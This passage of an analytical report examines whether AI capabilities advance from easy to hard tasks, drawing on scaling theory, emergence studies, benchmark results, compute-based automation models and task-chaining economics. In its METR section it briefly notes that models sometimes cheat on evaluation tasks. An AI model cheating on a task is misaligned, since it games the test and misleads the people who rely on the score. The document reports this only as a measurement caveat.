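The average score does no better than guessing because it gives every question the same chance of being answered correctly. A single good difficulty rating for each question would also beat 0.5, so the comparison doesn't show how much of ADeLe's success comes from having many scales. Six of the scales predicted almost as well as the full set. The predictions were also weaker for the most advanced model in the study, OpenAI's o1, and scored only 0.71 on new benchmarks. There were too few questions at the highest levels to challenge o1, and all the questions were in text.

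ADeLe's profiles show that models improve unevenly. Larger models scored higher on knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step gained most in logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding people's minds. A new model can therefore improve a lot on some questions and hardly at all on others of the same overall difficulty. The next section discusses why training has these effects.

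### Is human difficulty the wrong scale?

A supporter of the bottom-up claim could reply that copying symbols isn't an easy task for a model, even if people find it easy. On this view, models do progress from easy tasks to hard ones, but the order of difficulty is different for models than for people.

There is some evidence for such a scale. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, described in the first section, models missed certain easy words far too consistently for the errors to be random. Puzzles that were hard for one model also tended to be hard for the others, with a correlation of 0.46. This match was closer than the match between any model and people, though the two aren't strictly comparable.

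Human difficulty still carries some information about what models can do. Several studies of language compare the two directly:

| Study | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The Shared Word* (2026) | Dutch word puzzles | Models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved |
| *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) | Sentences that mislead the reader at first | Larger models ranked their difficulty more as people do |
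| *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) | Seven kinds of complicated sentence | Larger models mostly ranked them more as people do, but misleading sentences were unusually hard for models |
| *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) | Marking short written answers | Agreement among human markers did not predict how well models marked |

Of these results, the marking one is the weakest evidence about difficulty, because human markers also disagree when a question or its marking scheme is unclear. Even where the relation exists, it can be loose. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch puzzles that all three human judgements had got wrong, and the researchers who inspected those puzzles found no single reason for this.

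Human difficulty is therefore an imperfect scale for models, but replacing it doesn't automatically make the bottom-up claim hold. Epoch's difficulties come from the models' own scores, so they have the circularity described in the first section. ADeLe avoids this because it uses written definitions to set a question's demands, without reference to who gets it right. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) contrasts this with the usual practice in testing, where testers work out a question's difficulty from test takers' results.

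ADeLe's 18 scales don't put questions in a single order from easy to hard. One question is clearly easier than another only if it demands no more on any scale and less on at least one. If the scales were independent and had no ties, this rule would order half of all pairs with two scales, but only about one pair in 131,000 with 18. ADeLe's scales overlap and have many ties, so the rule can order far more pairs than that, but many still have no order. Someone who has seen a model draft a difficult contract can reasonably expect it to manage a shorter, more routine one on the same subject, but can't infer that it will count the clauses correctly.

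## How training decides which skills come first

The uneven gains in ADeLe's profiles suggest that what a model learns next depends partly on how developers train it. The order could depend on how often each skill is needed in the training data, how many steps it takes, how much practice on one task helps with another, and whether developers can easily score a task. Some of these factors tend to correlate with difficulty for humans, but none is the same as it.

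### How often the data calls for a skill

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict text. Its average error, called the loss, falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power or parameters. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that this smooth fall is made up of many small drops. In their account, a model learns separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, each of which it either has or lacks at any moment. One example they found in a small model is continuing a sequence of numbers.

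A skill that helps to predict one word in a hundred lowers the loss more than a skill that helps with one word in a million, so a model should learn the common skills first. Michaud and colleagues assume that the *k*-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to *k* to the power −(α + 1), where α is a positive number. They also assume that a model needs the same number of examples, τ, to learn any skill. With *D* training examples, the number of skills it learns is then:

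*n* ∝ (*D* / τ)^(1/(α + 1))

If α is 0.5, frequency falls as *k* to the power −1.5, and a model trained on ten times the data learns 10^(1/1.5), or about 4.6, times as many skills. The table shows the results if each training example uses exactly one skill and a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill.

| Rank of the skill | Share of examples that use it | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
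| 1st | 38% | 2,600 |
| 10th | 1.2% | 83,000 |
| 100th | 0.04% | 2.6 million |
| 1,000th | 0.001% | 83 million |

The formula does not include how hard people find a skill. A model should learn skills early or late depending on how often its training text requires them, even if people find the early ones hard and the late ones trivial.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. In each, a small neural network received a string of 0s and 1s and had to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions was odd. The subtasks were equally complex but differed in how often they appeared. The networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask went quickly from unsolved to solved, while average performance across all subtasks improved smoothly. Networks can therefore learn tasks in a particular order even when no task is harder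 than another.

The evidence from real text is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 correct predictions by a small language model and grouped them by which changes to the model's parameters would improve each one. If each group corresponds to a skill, skill frequency fell roughly as rank to the power −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, based on how fast loss falls in larger models. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it. Ten times the data would yield 8.4 times as many skills under the predicted exponent and 6.4 times as many under the measured one. They say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in separate units. On most words, the models improved at several sizes rather than at just one.

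Another simplification is that skills don't depend on one another. In the "Domino" model of *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a network learns skills one after another, and the number learned grows in proportion to the number of training steps. The paper finds that this fits some published scaling results better, though it doesn't claim the model is a full description of them. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists other accounts, including one in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

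### The order in which models learned 91 small tasks

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for a common order in which models learn skills during real pretraining. They used models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, whose developers had released copies saved during training. They tested copies saved roughly 20 billion tokens apart on 91 small tasks and recorded when each model first got 80% of the answers right on each task.

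Models learned skills in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, followed by simple operations such as putting a word in capitals. Logic and simple facts about the world came later, and multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning came last. People would probably rank many of these tasks in a similar order, although Liu and colleagues didn't measure how hard people find them.

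How often each skill appears in the training text may still explain much of this order. Two of the models trained on very different mixtures of text, one weighted towards code and the other towards ordinary language, yet their orders correlated at 0.87. This seems to be evidence against the frequency explanation, but basic skills such as copying may be common in both kinds of text.

The agreement also depends on how mastery is defined. The correlations dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with a set fraction of each model's own best score. They point out that a weak model can reach such a fraction early while still performing poorly on the task. This is a reasonable defence of the fixed threshold, but it means that the common order describes when models become competent rather than when they improve fastest.

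Of the 91 tasks, 38 combine simpler ones. For example, a model might have to turn "run" into "running" and then put it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, models mastered the combined task no earlier than its components. In 19 cases they mastered it before one of the components, and in 3 before both. This comparison was lenient, because ties counted as in order and the 20-billion-token gaps between copies make ties likely. Models usually master the components first, but they can evidently pass a test of the whole without passing a separate test of each part.

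### Many small steps in a row

A task with many steps is harder to get right, even if it requires no new skill. If a task needs 20 steps, each with the same chance of success, and one mistake ruins the result, a small improvement in each step makes a large difference to the chance of completing the task.

| Reliability of each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
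| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

The same calculation gives the longest chain that a model completes half the time, which is about 7 steps at 90% reliability and 69 at 99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this to explain how the length of tasks that models can do may keep growing exponentially even while their scores on short questions improve more and more slowly. The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable, just as Ord's constant failure rate, described earlier, assumes that failure is equally likely in every minute. It is only a rough guide, because the paper also found that the reliability of each step changes over a long task and that models may correct their mistakes.

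Among tasks composed of the same kind of step, shorter ones come first, so a model will manage five steps before it manages fifty. Length doesn't determine the order among tasks composed of different kinds of steps. A model that is 99% reliable at one kind of step will complete a chain of 20 more often than it completes a single step of another kind at which it is 75% reliable.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

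The jump from 12% to 82% is central to a long dispute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that no one could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, but the version with 13 billion parameters scored much higher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

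Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. If a sum is marked correct only when every digit is correct, steady improvement on each digit appears as a sudden jump in the score, as in the table above. Giving credit for each correct digit would show the steady improvement.

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the sudden jumps came from scoring that gives no partial credit. On six of their emergent tasks, the loss improved among small models even where the usual scores were near chance. They doubted that scoring was the full explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where answers can't be partly correct.

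Later studies suggest that the metric explains some of the jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored multiple-choice exams, including MMLU, by the probability a model gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also found sharp rises in the probability of the correct token and traced them to models abruptly learning which earlier parts of a text to attend to.

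Chance also affects which skills a model learns. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40 digits. The models at each size differed only in their random seed, which sets their starting parameters and the order of their data. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, models that had learned to handle longer sums and models that hadn't. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they could see either a smooth rise or a sudden jump in performance, depending on the seeds.

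The researchers found something similar in a real language model with 500 million parameters. They reset part of it and retrained it 80 times on a mixture containing 10% exam questions. Some copies learned to answer in multiple-choice form and others did not, whereas a model three times the size learned to do so every time.

Two training runs with the same data and the same number of parameters can differ in which of two skills they acquire, at least when the model is barely large enough for both. This limits how exact any order of skills can be. The broad order that Liu and colleagues found can still hold, because it covers tasks that models acquire at widely separated points. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, it is unsettled which sudden changes in behaviour reflect real changes inside a model.

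All-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to predict effects on work. A tax return with one wrong step is wrong, so the person relying on it would see a sudden improvement even if the model had improved smoothly at every step. Anyone tracking only finished returns would get little warning. A model that is 80% reliable at each step would look useless, even though it might gain the remaining reliability it needs in the next release or two.

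### From easy training questions to hard test questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that pretrained models often don't need to practise at each level of difficulty before moving to the next. If they did, training itself would force them to learn easy skills before hard ones. The main experiments used Llama-2-70b, a 70-billion-parameter model, on school science questions, high-school and college science, general-knowledge questions that require combining facts, and maths word problems.

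They compared the model's accuracy on hard questions after it had seen easy examples, hard examples or none. They then calculated what share of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

share recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Suppose a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones. The easy examples then provide 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do.

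In the study, the share was usually between 70% and 100%. This held for six measures of human difficulty, including school grade, expert rating and the number of reasoning steps. The training was very light, with eight or ten examples in the prompt or 160 examples for adjusting the model. When hard examples cost twice as much to collect, spending a fixed budget on easy ones more often than not gave better results on hard questions.

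The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the benefit and third-grade examples recovered 57%. The word problems seemed to transfer less well when Hase and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters instead of putting examples in the prompt.

Hase and colleagues think the easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, and they don't claim the model learned new skills. They also couldn't rule out that the test questions were in its pretraining data, so the model may have remembered some of the answers. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether a model can progress from easy problems to ones no one has solved.

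The addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues are a stricter test of whether easy practice carries over to harder problems, because their models were trained from scratch, without pretrained knowledge. Going from 35-digit to 40-digit sums is a small step, yet at many model sizes a good share of the models failed to generalize. Together, the two studies suggest that easy practice reliably helps with hard tasks when pretraining has already covered the underlying skill.

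When transfer works, progress runs less clearly from easy to hard, because a model that learns from easy questions how to use its knowledge also improves on hard ones at the same time. Similarly, in the MIT study, success on office tasks of every length rose together.

### Tasks that a program can mark

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and depends on scoring the model's attempts at tasks. Developers can use it on a large scale only when the scores are easy to produce and trustworthy. Tasks meet this condition when a program can mark the result right or wrong, as with code that has tests or a mathematical problem with a known answer. A program can't mark a legal strategy or a plan for reorganising a hospital ward in this way.

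The method also needs some successes to reinforce. If a model attempts the 20-step task 64 times and each step is 70% reliable, there is only a 5% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. At 80% the chance is 52%, and at 90% it is nearly certain. Training therefore favours learning the easier tasks first among checkable tasks of the same kind, but across different kinds of work it favours whatever a program can mark, however hard people find it.

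Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress: the general Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and one based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress had sped up on the first three. Two straight lines described it best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

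Programming and mathematics dominate the three measures that sped up, and Epoch AI notes that automatic checking makes both fields natural targets for reinforcement learning. But none of the four measures covers work that is hard to mark, so the report can't show that such work improved more slowly. Reasoning models also differ from earlier ones in several ways at once, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer.

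Models have improved faster on METR's automatically marked software tasks than on the MIT study's human-rated office tasks. This also suggests the same conclusion, though the two studies differ in many ways.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of original mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, provides the clearest case of AI solving hard tasks early. Its top level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that are difficult even for specialists. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, according to the technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

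The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, the best model of July 2025 would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

Very few people could solve any of these problems, but almost anyone can fold laundry, which home robots still hadn't mastered at the start of 2026. A ranking by human difficulty would have put laundry first. Within mathematics, however, progress did run from easier to harder problems. By METR's estimates, models in 2025 could solve contest problems that take a person about an hour, but they still failed nearly all of Tier 4.

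Feedback explains both facts, because reinforcement learning can start with contest problems and move on to harder ones as the model begins to succeed. But mathematics also has a large written literature and requires no physical dexterity, and a model can work on a problem without waiting for anyone. We can't tell from the record alone which of these advantages mattered most.

### A search for causes in METR's tasks

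METR's data allow a more direct test, because models do much better on some software tasks than on others of the same length. In 2026 a researcher tried to find out what the unusually easy tasks have in common. The researcher averaged the success rates of four recent models on each task (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex), then subtracted the rate that METR's curve predicts from the task's length. A task counts as unusually easy if, for example, the models succeed 80% of the time when the curve predicts 50%.

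GPT-5.4 then examined each task with the same tools as an agent attempting it and answered about 25 yes-or-no questions. The questions included whether an agent could check its exact score any number of times, whether the task resembled the ones models train on, whether known methods were enough to solve it, and whether an agent could improve its result in small steps.

These properties barely predicted which tasks were unusually easy. The three that the researcher had named in advance as the most promising had small and uncertain effects, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. In a wider set, also chosen in advance, only whether an agent could solve the task by combining methods it already knew had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. That effect was barely significant, and on only one of three measures.

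The researcher warned against reading too much into this. GPT-5.4 may have misjudged some properties, and the researcher checked only a small number of its answers. A yes or no is a crude way to describe a property such as similarity to training data. Errors in the human working times would make tasks look easier or harder for models than they are. When a model cheats on a task, it scores zero, even if it could have solved the task honestly. The properties may also overlap in ways this method can't separate.

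The biggest limitation is that a program can mark every task in the sample. The feedback explanation predicts a difference between such tasks and work that no program can mark, so the sample can't test that prediction. The questions about checking also covered only whether the agent could check its own work during an attempt, not whether developers could have used similar tasks for training.

The null result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that models improved at software and mathematics before other work because of feedback. It is stronger evidence against claims that a short list of properties can predict which software task models will master next. The researcher still believes that models' abilities are uneven even within METR's tasks. Their best guess is that models do better on tasks close to their training and on tasks where they can improve a result gradually, though the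 analysis failed to confirm either idea.

### What developers choose to work on

Developers' choices about which skills to train may explain the order as well as checkability does. Epoch AI says that AI companies explicitly targeted programming and mathematics. Apart from easy marking, companies had reason to target programming because programmers pay for coding tools and AI researchers can use the tools themselves. METR raised both explanations when it speculated about why agents did better on MirrorCode, a newer set of programming tasks, than on METR's own tasks. The precise, checkable instructions may have helped, or companies may already have been training on similar tasks.

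Checkable tasks that developers neglect could separate the two causes. WeirdML's tasks nearly fit this description. A program can score the results, and Epoch AI says that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on WeirdML's conditions, which give models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML was the one measure on which progress did not speed up. This evidence is thin, because the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

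Counting the zeros in a table is an even simpler example. A computer can easily produce and mark unlimited numbers of such tables, yet the models that Belotti and colleagues tested usually miscounted, perhaps partly because their answers had a strict length limit. Models probably didn't master this task early because no one had much reason to train them for it, even though it is easy to check.

The opposite case would be work that developers prioritize but can't easily mark. If models improved at such work as quickly as they do in mathematics, the choice of targets would matter more than feedback, but none of Epoch AI's four measures covers it. The two causes will remain hard to separate as long as companies prefer targets they can mark. The distinction matters for predicting progress because a company can change its targets from one model to the next, while the range of tasks a program can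 mark changes slowly.

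## From what AI can do to what gets automated

Once AI can do a task, employers still have to decide whether to use it, so they may automate tasks in a different order from the one in which AI became able to do them. Several economic models of automation rank all tasks by the computing power a machine needs for them, and assume that AI progresses from the least demanding tasks to the most demanding.

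### Ranking tasks by computing power

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to go from being ready for 20% of cognitive tasks to being ready for all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. He counted AI as ready for a task if employers would find it profitable to use and could adapt their work within a year. He measured progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the operations counts as a tenfold increase.

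Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20% of them, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He interpolates to estimate the requirement for shares in between. If human investment alone drove progress, effective compute would grow roughly threefold a year, and AI would go from 20% of the tasks to all of them in eight years. In his full model, AI also speeds up research and economic growth, and the median result is three years. In a tenth of the simulations, the transition takes less than ten months, and in another tenth it takes more than twelve years.

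Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by the computing power needed to carry them out, not by what it takes to train the AI. In their model, machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially over time, and only people can do the rest.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) gives the simplest formula:

share of tasks AI can do = *s* + (1 − *s*) × (log *C* − log *L*) / (log *T* − log *L*)

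Here *C* is the effective compute behind the best system, *s* is the share of tasks AI can do at the start, *L* is the level of compute at which that share begins to rise, and *T* is the level at which AI can do all tasks. If *s* is 10%, *L* is 10²⁸ FLOP and *T* is 10³² FLOP, a system with 10³⁰ FLOP can do 55% of tasks. Developers can also make up for too little training by using more computing power each time the system runs, so AI can become able to do a task while it is still expensive to run.

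The formula spreads tasks evenly over the logarithm of compute, but other distributions give a very different pace. The table compares two invented distributions, with effective compute starting at 10²⁴ FLOP and growing tenfold a year. In one, the tasks' requirements are spread evenly over the logarithm of compute between 10²⁴ and 10³² FLOP. In the other, they form a bell curve around 10²⁸ FLOP with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude.

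| Year | Effective compute (FLOP) | Tasks AI can do, even spread | Tasks AI can do, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 0% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 10²⁶ | 25% | 9% |
| 3 | 10²⁷ | 37.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 10²⁸ | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 10²⁹ | 62.5% | 75% |
| 6 | 10³⁰ | 75% | 91% |
| 8 | 10³² | 100% | 99.6% |

If tasks are spread evenly, AI gains 12.5% of them every year. If they are clustered, it starts more slowly, then gains the middle 68% in three years. Someone who watched only the first two years would expect the clustered economy to change less.

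Korinek and Suh create their scenarios by varying this distribution. If some tasks are endlessly complex, people always have work left to do. If complexity has an upper limit, as it might because the human brain's computing power is finite, AI can eventually do every task. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, calls the distribution the key difference between them. Full automation takes 20 years in one scenario and 5 in another that has fewer very complex tasks. But Korinek and Suh chose these distributions to match the range of dates that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested, so the dates are assumptions of the model rather than findings.

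### One ladder for every kind of work

The distribution changes only how fast AI moves through the tasks. AI masters them in the same order in both columns of the table, because each model assumes that all work can be ranked on a single scale of compute. The models don't base this scale on measurements of what real tasks require.

*GATE* lists several limitations of this assumption. Its tasks differ only in complexity, so it has no separate category for manual work, where AI has progressed more slowly. It also leaves out training data. If robots need recordings of physical work that nobody has made, extra computing power may not bring laundry folding any closer, and the task has no fixed place on the ladder. Effective compute also treats all improvements in algorithms alike, although *GATE* acknowledges that some only make existing abilities cheaper, while others make new tasks possible.

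In *GATE*, economic incentives can change when tasks are automated, but not the order. This conflicts with the evidence in the previous section that developers target particular skills, such as programming. Davidson allows for one difference between fields by assuming that AI can take over tasks in software and hardware research somewhat more easily than tasks in the wider economy. Korinek and Suh treat physical and cognitive tasks separately in an extension of their model.

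One could defend the single ladder by placing each task at the level of effective compute at which AI first manages it, but the order would then be right by definition, which is the circularity described in the first section. This may do little harm to estimates of how fast output or wages will change, since these need only the number of tasks on each rung. But it makes the ladder useless for predicting whether AI will change accounting before plumbing.

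Even if AI did move through tasks in a fixed order, that order wouldn't match how hard people find them, for the reasons given in the first section. Korinek and Suh say this themselves, so someone who accepts Moravec's paradox could also accept their ranking.

### Small tasks and whole jobs

The tasks in Korinek and Suh's model are much smaller than the ones in O*NET. For example, O*NET lists "teach theories, principles, and methods of economics" as a single task for economists. Korinek and Suh break it down into recalling theories, preparing slides, answering questions, marking problem sets and noticing from students' faces whether they are following. These parts may differ greatly in how hard they are for AI.

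AI can take over a whole task only when it can do the most demanding part. If each O*NET task had ten parts of random difficulty, AI that could do half of all the parts in the economy could complete only about one task in a thousand. AI that could do 90% of the parts could complete about a third of the tasks. The parts of a real task are probably closer in difficulty than this, which would let AI complete more tasks early on.

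In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member tried to hand over three real work tasks to AI agents, including rebuilding the interactive website for *GATE*. The writer gave the agents up to an hour on each task, then forecast when AI would have a 50% chance of doing it well enough to use.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the *GATE* website | Working site with wrong results and missing features | Late 2027 |
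| Move a finished article into two publishing systems | Main text copied into one, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |
| Write an article from supplied data | Readable, but easier to rewrite than to correct | Late 2028 or early 2029 |

Building the website would take a person several days, while moving an article takes the writer about two hours of tedious work. The writer finds writing an article much easier than building the website, but expects AI to be able to build the website first, because programming is more profitable and easier to judge. These are one person's forecasts about three tasks chosen partly because they seemed hard for AI. Agents have improved since February 2026, so the failures are now weak evidence.

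The writer doesn't expect to lose the job once AI can do all three tasks. If AI became better at preparing podcast questions, for instance, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. It's hard to predict which part of a job will limit automation, so someone who forecasts automation from a short list of tasks will probably expect it too soon.

### Why a firm might automate a hard step

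A firm can also hand over a step that AI does badly. In the chaining model of Demirer and colleagues, described briefly in the first section, a job is a fixed sequence of steps. AI completes a step of difficulty *d* with probability *a*ᵈ, where *a* is the quality of the AI. A worker checks the result, and if it is wrong, the AI tries again. If each check takes *t* minutes, the expected time is:

expected minutes = *t* / *a*ᵈ

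The worker can also let AI do several consecutive steps and check only the final result. The AI then has to get every step right, so the difficulties of the steps add up, but the worker does only one check per attempt.

Suppose a job has three steps with difficulties of 1, 10 and 1, and the quality of the AI is 0.9. Each check takes 10 minutes. By hand, each easy step takes 15 minutes and the hard step takes 20. With AI, each easy step would take 11.1 minutes and the hard step would take 28.7. A worker who considers each step separately therefore uses AI for the easy steps and does the hard one by hand, which takes 42.2 minutes in total.

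If AI does all three steps in a row, the job takes 10 / 0.9¹², or 35.4 minutes. The firm therefore automates the hard step, even though a person does it faster. Chaining the hard step with only one easy step would not be worthwhile, because the whole job would take 43 minutes. The saving comes from removing the break between the two easy steps.

| Quality of the AI (*a*) | Hard step alone with AI | Whole job, each step done the cheaper way | Whole job as one chain |
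|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 50.8 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 70.3 minutes |
| 0.90 | 28.7 minutes | 42.2 minutes | 35.4 minutes |
| 0.95 | 16.7 minutes | 37.8 minutes | 18.5 minutes |

In this example, AI would have to reach a quality of about 0.93 to be worth using for the hard step alone. The surrounding steps in the chain lower that threshold to about 0.89, so the hard step is automated sooner.

The order of the steps matters too. If the hard step came last, the worker could have AI do both easy steps in one chain, which takes 12.3 minutes, and then do the hard step by hand in 20. The total of 32.3 minutes is less than the 35.4 minutes for automating everything, so the worker would keep doing the hard step by hand. The three steps rank the same by difficulty in both jobs, so the ranking alone doesn't determine whether the hard step gets automated.

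Demirer and colleagues make a similar point with a job that has four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the two kinds of step alternate, the cheapest arrangement uses no AI. When the two steps AI does fairly well are next to each other, the cheapest arrangement uses AI for both. Any exposure index that only counts the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could help with would give both versions of the job the same score, even though only one would use AI.

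Steady improvement in AI can also produce sudden changes in how firms use it. In the three-step job, raising the AI's quality from 0.85 to 0.88 saves less than a minute, because the worker still does the hard step by hand. Raising it from 0.89 to 0.92 saves 13 minutes, because the improvement now applies to the whole chain.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a chain takes no longer to check than its last step. If checking the combined work took 12 minutes instead of 10, the three-step chain would no longer save time, and the worker would go back to doing the hard step by hand. Demirer and colleagues say the effect would survive longer checks as long as the extra time was less than the added step would otherwise take. That condition is too weak for this example. Two extra minutes are far less than the 20 minutes the hard step takes by hand, but the worker needs about 3.5 checks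 on average, so the checks add 7 minutes in total, more than the 6.8 minutes the chain saves. Longer checks are also likely in practice, because a report based on the wrong data can look like a good one, and finding the error may mean redoing the analysis. The model also assumes that the worker catches every mistake and that failures in different steps are independent.

### Signs of chaining in real work

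Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in two collections of workflows. One contains 13,482 steps from business processes such as procurement, in an order recorded by people who do the work. The other consists of O*NET occupations. O*NET doesn't record the order in which people do their tasks, so the researchers had a language model arrange them. They then used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to mark which tasks people already used AI for.

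Tasks done with AI tended to be next to each other. The average unbroken run was 1.45 tasks long in the occupations and 1.16 steps long in the business processes, both longer than in random rearrangements of the same data. The runs were still very short. Since a single task counts as a run of one, more than half of them must have contained only one task or step.

The researchers also compared similar tasks in different occupations. People were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the task immediately before or after, a sizeable difference given that they used AI for only 13% of O*NET tasks overall. Using AI for a task two places away had no clear effect. Among occupations with the same share of tasks suited to AI, people used AI for fewer of these tasks when they were scattered through the work.

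These patterns fit the model, but they don't show that workers skip the intermediate checks. Neighbouring tasks often involve the same documents and software, and a worker who has learned to use AI for one may then try it on the next. The data record which tasks people brought to Claude, but not whether they brought several in a single request.

### Who keeps the remaining work

AI need not move up through an organisation from junior staff's tasks to senior staff's, though people often imagine it will. Demirer and colleagues' model of how firms redesign jobs in the long run shows why. In the model, a job's wage is proportional to all the skills it requires, and the worker earns that wage even while doing simple tasks. Dividing the work between two people avoids paying that wage for simple tasks, but each handover takes time.

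If an expert task requires 9 units of skill, a routine task requires 1, and each takes an hour, one expert doing both costs (9 + 1) × 2, or 20. If the expert instead spends 15 minutes handing the routine task to a junior colleague, the cost is 9 × 1.25 for the expert plus 1 for the junior, or 12.25, so the firm hires the junior.

If AI can do the routine task and the expert needs ten minutes to check it, the expert can do the whole job at a cost of 10 × 1.17, or 11.7, and the junior job disappears. If AI can instead do the expert task, and checking it takes half an hour and only 3 units of skill, a single less skilled worker can check the expert task and do the routine one by hand. That costs 4 × 1.5, or 6, and the expert's job disappears.

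Whether AI favours senior or junior staff depends heavily on how much expertise it takes to check its work. AI favours senior staff if checking a contract requires a good lawyer, but it may favour junior staff if a beginner can check the contract against a list. Demirer and colleagues don't predict which way jobs will change, and say that someone would have to measure how much expertise checking requires to find out.

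### What people hand to Claude

The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, based on conversations from the previous November, found that Claude users' tasks tended to require more education than tasks in the economy as a whole. If people handed over work from the bottom up, they would use AI mostly for tasks that require little education before moving on to harder ones. The occupations in which Claude could do a large part of the work also varied widely in skill, and included data entry keyers and database architects.

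The higher wages of people who do college-level work probably explain more of this than greater time savings on complex tasks do. *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), an unofficial summary of the January edition, gives a 12-fold speedup for college-level tasks and a 9-fold speedup for high-school-level tasks. At those rates, an hour's work takes 5 minutes and just under 7 minutes respectively, so the savings differ by less than 2 minutes per hour. As The Decoder explains, Anthropic had Claude estimate these measures from transcripts, so they carry whatever errors Claude makes in judging its own work.

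By February 2026, use of the Claude chat application had moved towards simpler tasks. The ten most common tasks had fallen from 24% to 19% of conversations, according to The Decoder. Programming was increasingly moving to other software, which would remove some demanding work from the chat figures.

The average task can also become simpler when many new users bring simpler requests, even if nobody changes how they use AI. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that people who had used Claude for at least six months brought tasks with a 6% higher education level than other users did, and had a 10% higher success rate. These differences could reflect learning or the kind of person who signed up early, so they don't show that individuals progress from easy tasks to hard ones.

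People also use different products for different work. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* describes Anthropic's analysis of 1.2 million sessions with Cowork, an agent for office tasks, from May 2026. About a third of the sessions involved business operations, such as combining status updates into a report, and a sixth involved writing and presentations. Software development made up only 8.7%, because programmers mostly use a separate tool.

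Anthropic calls much of this "the work around the work", meaning chores that come with almost every office job but are rarely anyone's main responsibility. A lawyer might use AI to format and file documents, and a hiring manager might use it to schedule interviews. Both are handing over the easy parts of a senior job, so automation looks bottom-up within the job, but it isn't moving from junior staff to senior staff.

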